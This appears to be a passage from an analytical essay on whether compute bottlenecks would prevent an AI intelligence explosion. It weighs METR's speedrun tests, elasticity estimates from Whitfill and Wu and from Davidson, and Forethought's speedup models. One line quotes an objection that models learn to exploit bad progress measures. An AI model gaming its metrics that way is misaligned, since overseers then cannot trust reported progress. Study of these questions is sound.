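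Spending more on today's agents does not turn them into full researchers. METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor, for each 1% improvement. It then ran agents on a record from March 2026. The budget above which people were the better value ranged from zero to $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements before returns diminished.

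In most of these runs, tokens cost less than experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the total. The agents had continuous use of four servers of H100s to test their ideas, though METR thinks a better setup would have needed fewer experiments.

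## Would fewer researchers stop the intelligence explosion?

When experiments cost more than tokens, as they did in most of METR's speedrun tests, a lab needs chips both to run its automated researchers and to test their ideas. Inference Magazine based its case against a fast intelligence explosion on the competition between these two uses.

### Researchers or experiments

In January 2025, the magazine guessed that a lab spends about 60% of its compute on serving customers, 20% on training its largest model, 10% on experiments and 10% on everything else, such as safety research and synthetic data. If automated researchers take their chips from the experiments, they slow down the research they are supposed to speed up. Sholto Douglas, then a Google DeepMind researcher, had guessed that the company's Gemini program would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. The magazine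 concluded that a lab should not run any copies until their ideas are better than its best people's.

This argument works best against estimates like Davidson's, in which the copies take over the cluster that trained them and leave no compute to train the next model. Aschenbrenner counts the whole GPU fleet and reserves half of it for experiments, far more than 10%. His automated researchers would mostly use compute that would otherwise serve paying customers.

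Whether a lab should run any copies also depends on how much each one costs to run. On the magazine's split, OpenAI would have had 174,000 H100-equivalents for experiments at the end of 2025. If it gave up a tenth of them, those 17,400 chips would support 87,000 to 870,000 digital workers at the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks. At Greenblatt's price of $3,000 an hour, with chips at $3 an hour, the same chips would do the work of about 70 people. A lab with 1,000 researchers could sensibly refuse to trade a tenth of its experiments for 70 more, but it would have much less reason to refuse 87,000 if they could do research. The magazine lists very low running costs among the things that would prove it wrong, along with models that can predict the results of experiments without running them.

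Labs can also move compute from customers to research. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that inference had grown from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to half or more, although labs would rather spend the money on training. But in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he and Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed a shift back toward research. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese news summary of the interview, labs expect a higher return from improving their own models than from selling tokens, and are putting most of their new compute into research. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity that cost $10 million to $15 million,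 so the revenue from one megawatt used for customers could fund two to four megawatts of research.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay also argues that automated researchers might stay expensive even if each needs few chips. If one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, he argued, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times its spot price. At that rent, the 5 million H100-equivalents that Aschenbrenner sets aside for researchers would be worth $1.25 trillion a year to other users. Millions of new engineers might lower the price of engineering, but Patel doubted it would fall far, because economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run.

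A lab that already owns or leases its chips would give up this rent as revenue rather than pay it in cash, which is a reason to run fewer researchers than the chips allow. But if the lab expected those researchers to set off an intelligence explosion, it would also expect to gain far more from them than the rent.

### Ten times more from the same experiments

To produce the tenfold acceleration that Situational Awareness predicts, the automated researchers would have to learn ten times as much from the same experiment compute. Colleagues at AI labs told Aschenbrenner that avoiding trivial bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the informative ones would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate, and he forecasts that a lab's training cluster could train 100,000 GPT-4-level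 models in a year. He expects better intuition to help too. An intern at a leading lab told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because he could already predict the results.

Aschenbrenner imagines the automated researchers spending centuries' worth of thought choosing and designing the right experiment, which Inference Magazine considered astronomically expensive. Whether it is depends on the hourly price. A century of continuous thought costs $158,000 at Aschenbrenner's 18 cents an hour, but $105 million at the $120 an hour that Ord found for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. At the higher price, a lab might pay for a century of thought before its largest training run, but not before a small test.

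The objection Aschenbrenner found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress on leading models. If research effort matters so much, why don't the academics contribute more? Bradbury answered that they don't have enough compute.

Aschenbrenner replied that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable to lab researchers, that most of them did not work on language models until recently, and that they don't know the labs' unpublished methods. He also said that Google DeepMind was rumored to have much more experiment compute than OpenAI without progressing much faster. Neither example is conclusive, because academics lack both compute and inside knowledge, so we can't tell from their record which of the two holds them back, and the Google comparison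 rests on a rumor.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a study by the research organization Forethought, reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who expected a real but limited acceleration. Asked to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, they guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. Coding time is the main limit on small experiments, so a lab with abundant AI labor could run many more of them. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher thought that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-2.

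The interviewers spoke to only five people, from their own networks, in March 2024. The scenario also assumed that the company had enough extra chips to run all the copies, so Inference Magazine's tradeoff did not arise.

### Can labor replace compute?

Economists would treat research labor and experiment compute as two inputs to production. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for a fixed amount of compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute caps the speed of progress however many researchers there are.

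Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model of an AI lab. The rate at which algorithms improve depends on how good they already are, and on a combination of experiment compute and labor. Once AI can replace human researchers, labor is the number of humans plus the number of copies:

copies = efficiency of algorithms × inference compute ÷ compute needed per copy

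Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu ask whether this loop produces explosive growth while the stock of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, growth is explosive as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

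Neither condition includes the compute needed per copy. If each copy needs a lot of compute, AI labor is small at first compared with human labor and the loop starts slowly. But in this model, high compute needs can only delay an explosion that would have happened with lower ones, while a low elasticity can prevent an explosion altogether.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58. They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest model. These experiments become more expensive as models grow, and under this assumption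 the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

We cannot tell from the data which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute.

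Tom Davidson takes a more theoretical approach in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula in which C is experiment compute and L is research labor, both measured relative to today:

speed of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) is another way of writing the elasticity. It is zero when the elasticity is 1, a case called Cobb-Douglas, and negative when the elasticity is lower. With fixed compute and unlimited labor, progress can be at most twice as fast as today if ρ is −1, about 6 times as fast if it is −0.4, and 32 times as fast if it is −0.2. Economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used a figure from US manufacturing, equivalent to about −0.4, to argue that a software-driven explosion would soon fizzle out.

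Davidson thinks values between −0.2 and 0 are more likely for AI research. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can rise even when the number of chips does not. The world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

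That last argument is also a good reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate. Davidson's belief that a maximum speedup below ten is implausible is less well supported, because it rests on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will improve effective compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year. Aschenbrenner called an improvement of that size in a year "highly plausible".

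### What a smaller workforce could do

Davidson's formula can show how much more slowly software would improve with fewer than 100 million automated researchers. The table gives new calculations for a lab that starts with 1,000 human researchers and keeps its experiment compute fixed. Each entry is how many times faster the lab's software would improve.

| Assumption | 20,000 researchers | 1 million | 100 million | Unlimited |
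|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.4 (US manufacturing) | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| ρ = −0.2 (low end of Davidson's likely range) | 3.6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.5 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

At a ρ of −0.2, cutting the number of researchers from 100 million to 1 million would halve the speedup, leaving just enough for Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration. At GPT-5's token use, half of his fleet would support 500,000 to 5 million researchers, who would speed up progress 9 to 14 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same 99% cut would reduce the speedup much more, but 100,000 researchers would be enough for a tenfold acceleration. At a ρ of −0.4, no number of researchers would be enough.

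The two objections about compute therefore weaken each other. If a shortage of experiments severely limits progress, most of the 100 million researchers would have added little, so losing them to a shortage of inference compute makes little difference. If experiments are only a mild constraint, a far smaller workforce can still speed up progress dramatically. The number of researchers matters most at the low end of the range. Greenblatt's 20,000 would speed up progress only three to four and a half times under any of these assumptions, although he expected their number to grow quickly.

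The formula treats all researchers as equally good and ignores duplicated effort, and accounting for either could change these results. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. A thousand researchers working at once will also often try the same idea.

Speed matters for the same reason. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a Cobb-Douglas model that allows for duplicated work. In that model, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times faster. On those assumptions, 1 million researchers at human speed would accelerate the lab in the table about 8 times, instead of 32 times without duplication. The same total, run as 10,000 copies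 at 100 times human speed, would accelerate it 20 times. An operator who can trade copies for speed, as Aschenbrenner proposed, can recover much of the acceleration lost to duplication.

The table gives only the initial speedup. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software quality. Forethought estimates that it yields 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first.

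Forethought's example scenario starts with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. That is equivalent to 900,000 human researchers, less than 1% of Aschenbrenner's 100 million. They initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, even though the model holds compute constant. Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress will then fit into one year, and about 20% for at least ten years. Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude correspond to about five years on this scale, because effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and admits to guessing some of the inputs, but the model shows that the case for an intelligence explosion no longer depends on having 100 million researchers.

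### Ability or numbers

So far, the models' lack of ability has held back automated research more than a shortage of copies has. In 2025, OpenAI already had enough tokens for Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers, but no number of GPT-5 copies could have done a researcher's job.

There is disagreement about how soon models will be able to do the whole job. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is transforming engineering and research at the labs but argues that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. Dwarkesh Patel came to the opposite view in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He reasons that AI research, like the mathematics in which models have recently solved famous problems, rewards persistence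 and connecting ideas from different fields, and that a lab needs methods that work more than it needs new theories.

Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work, because models learn to exploit a bad one. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text unseen in training. This answer is strong for research on the first stage of training, where the goal is to improve that very measure, but weaker for abilities that nobody yet knows how to score, such as choosing which line of research to pursue.

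Partial automation already appears to be speeding up research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

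A doubling is far short of an intelligence explosion, but it fits the slower timetable in Situational Awareness. In that timetable, AI that can almost replace an engineer speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, AI that can do more than 90% of a researcher's job speeds it up at least threefold. The tenfold acceleration comes in 2028 or 2029, after full automation.
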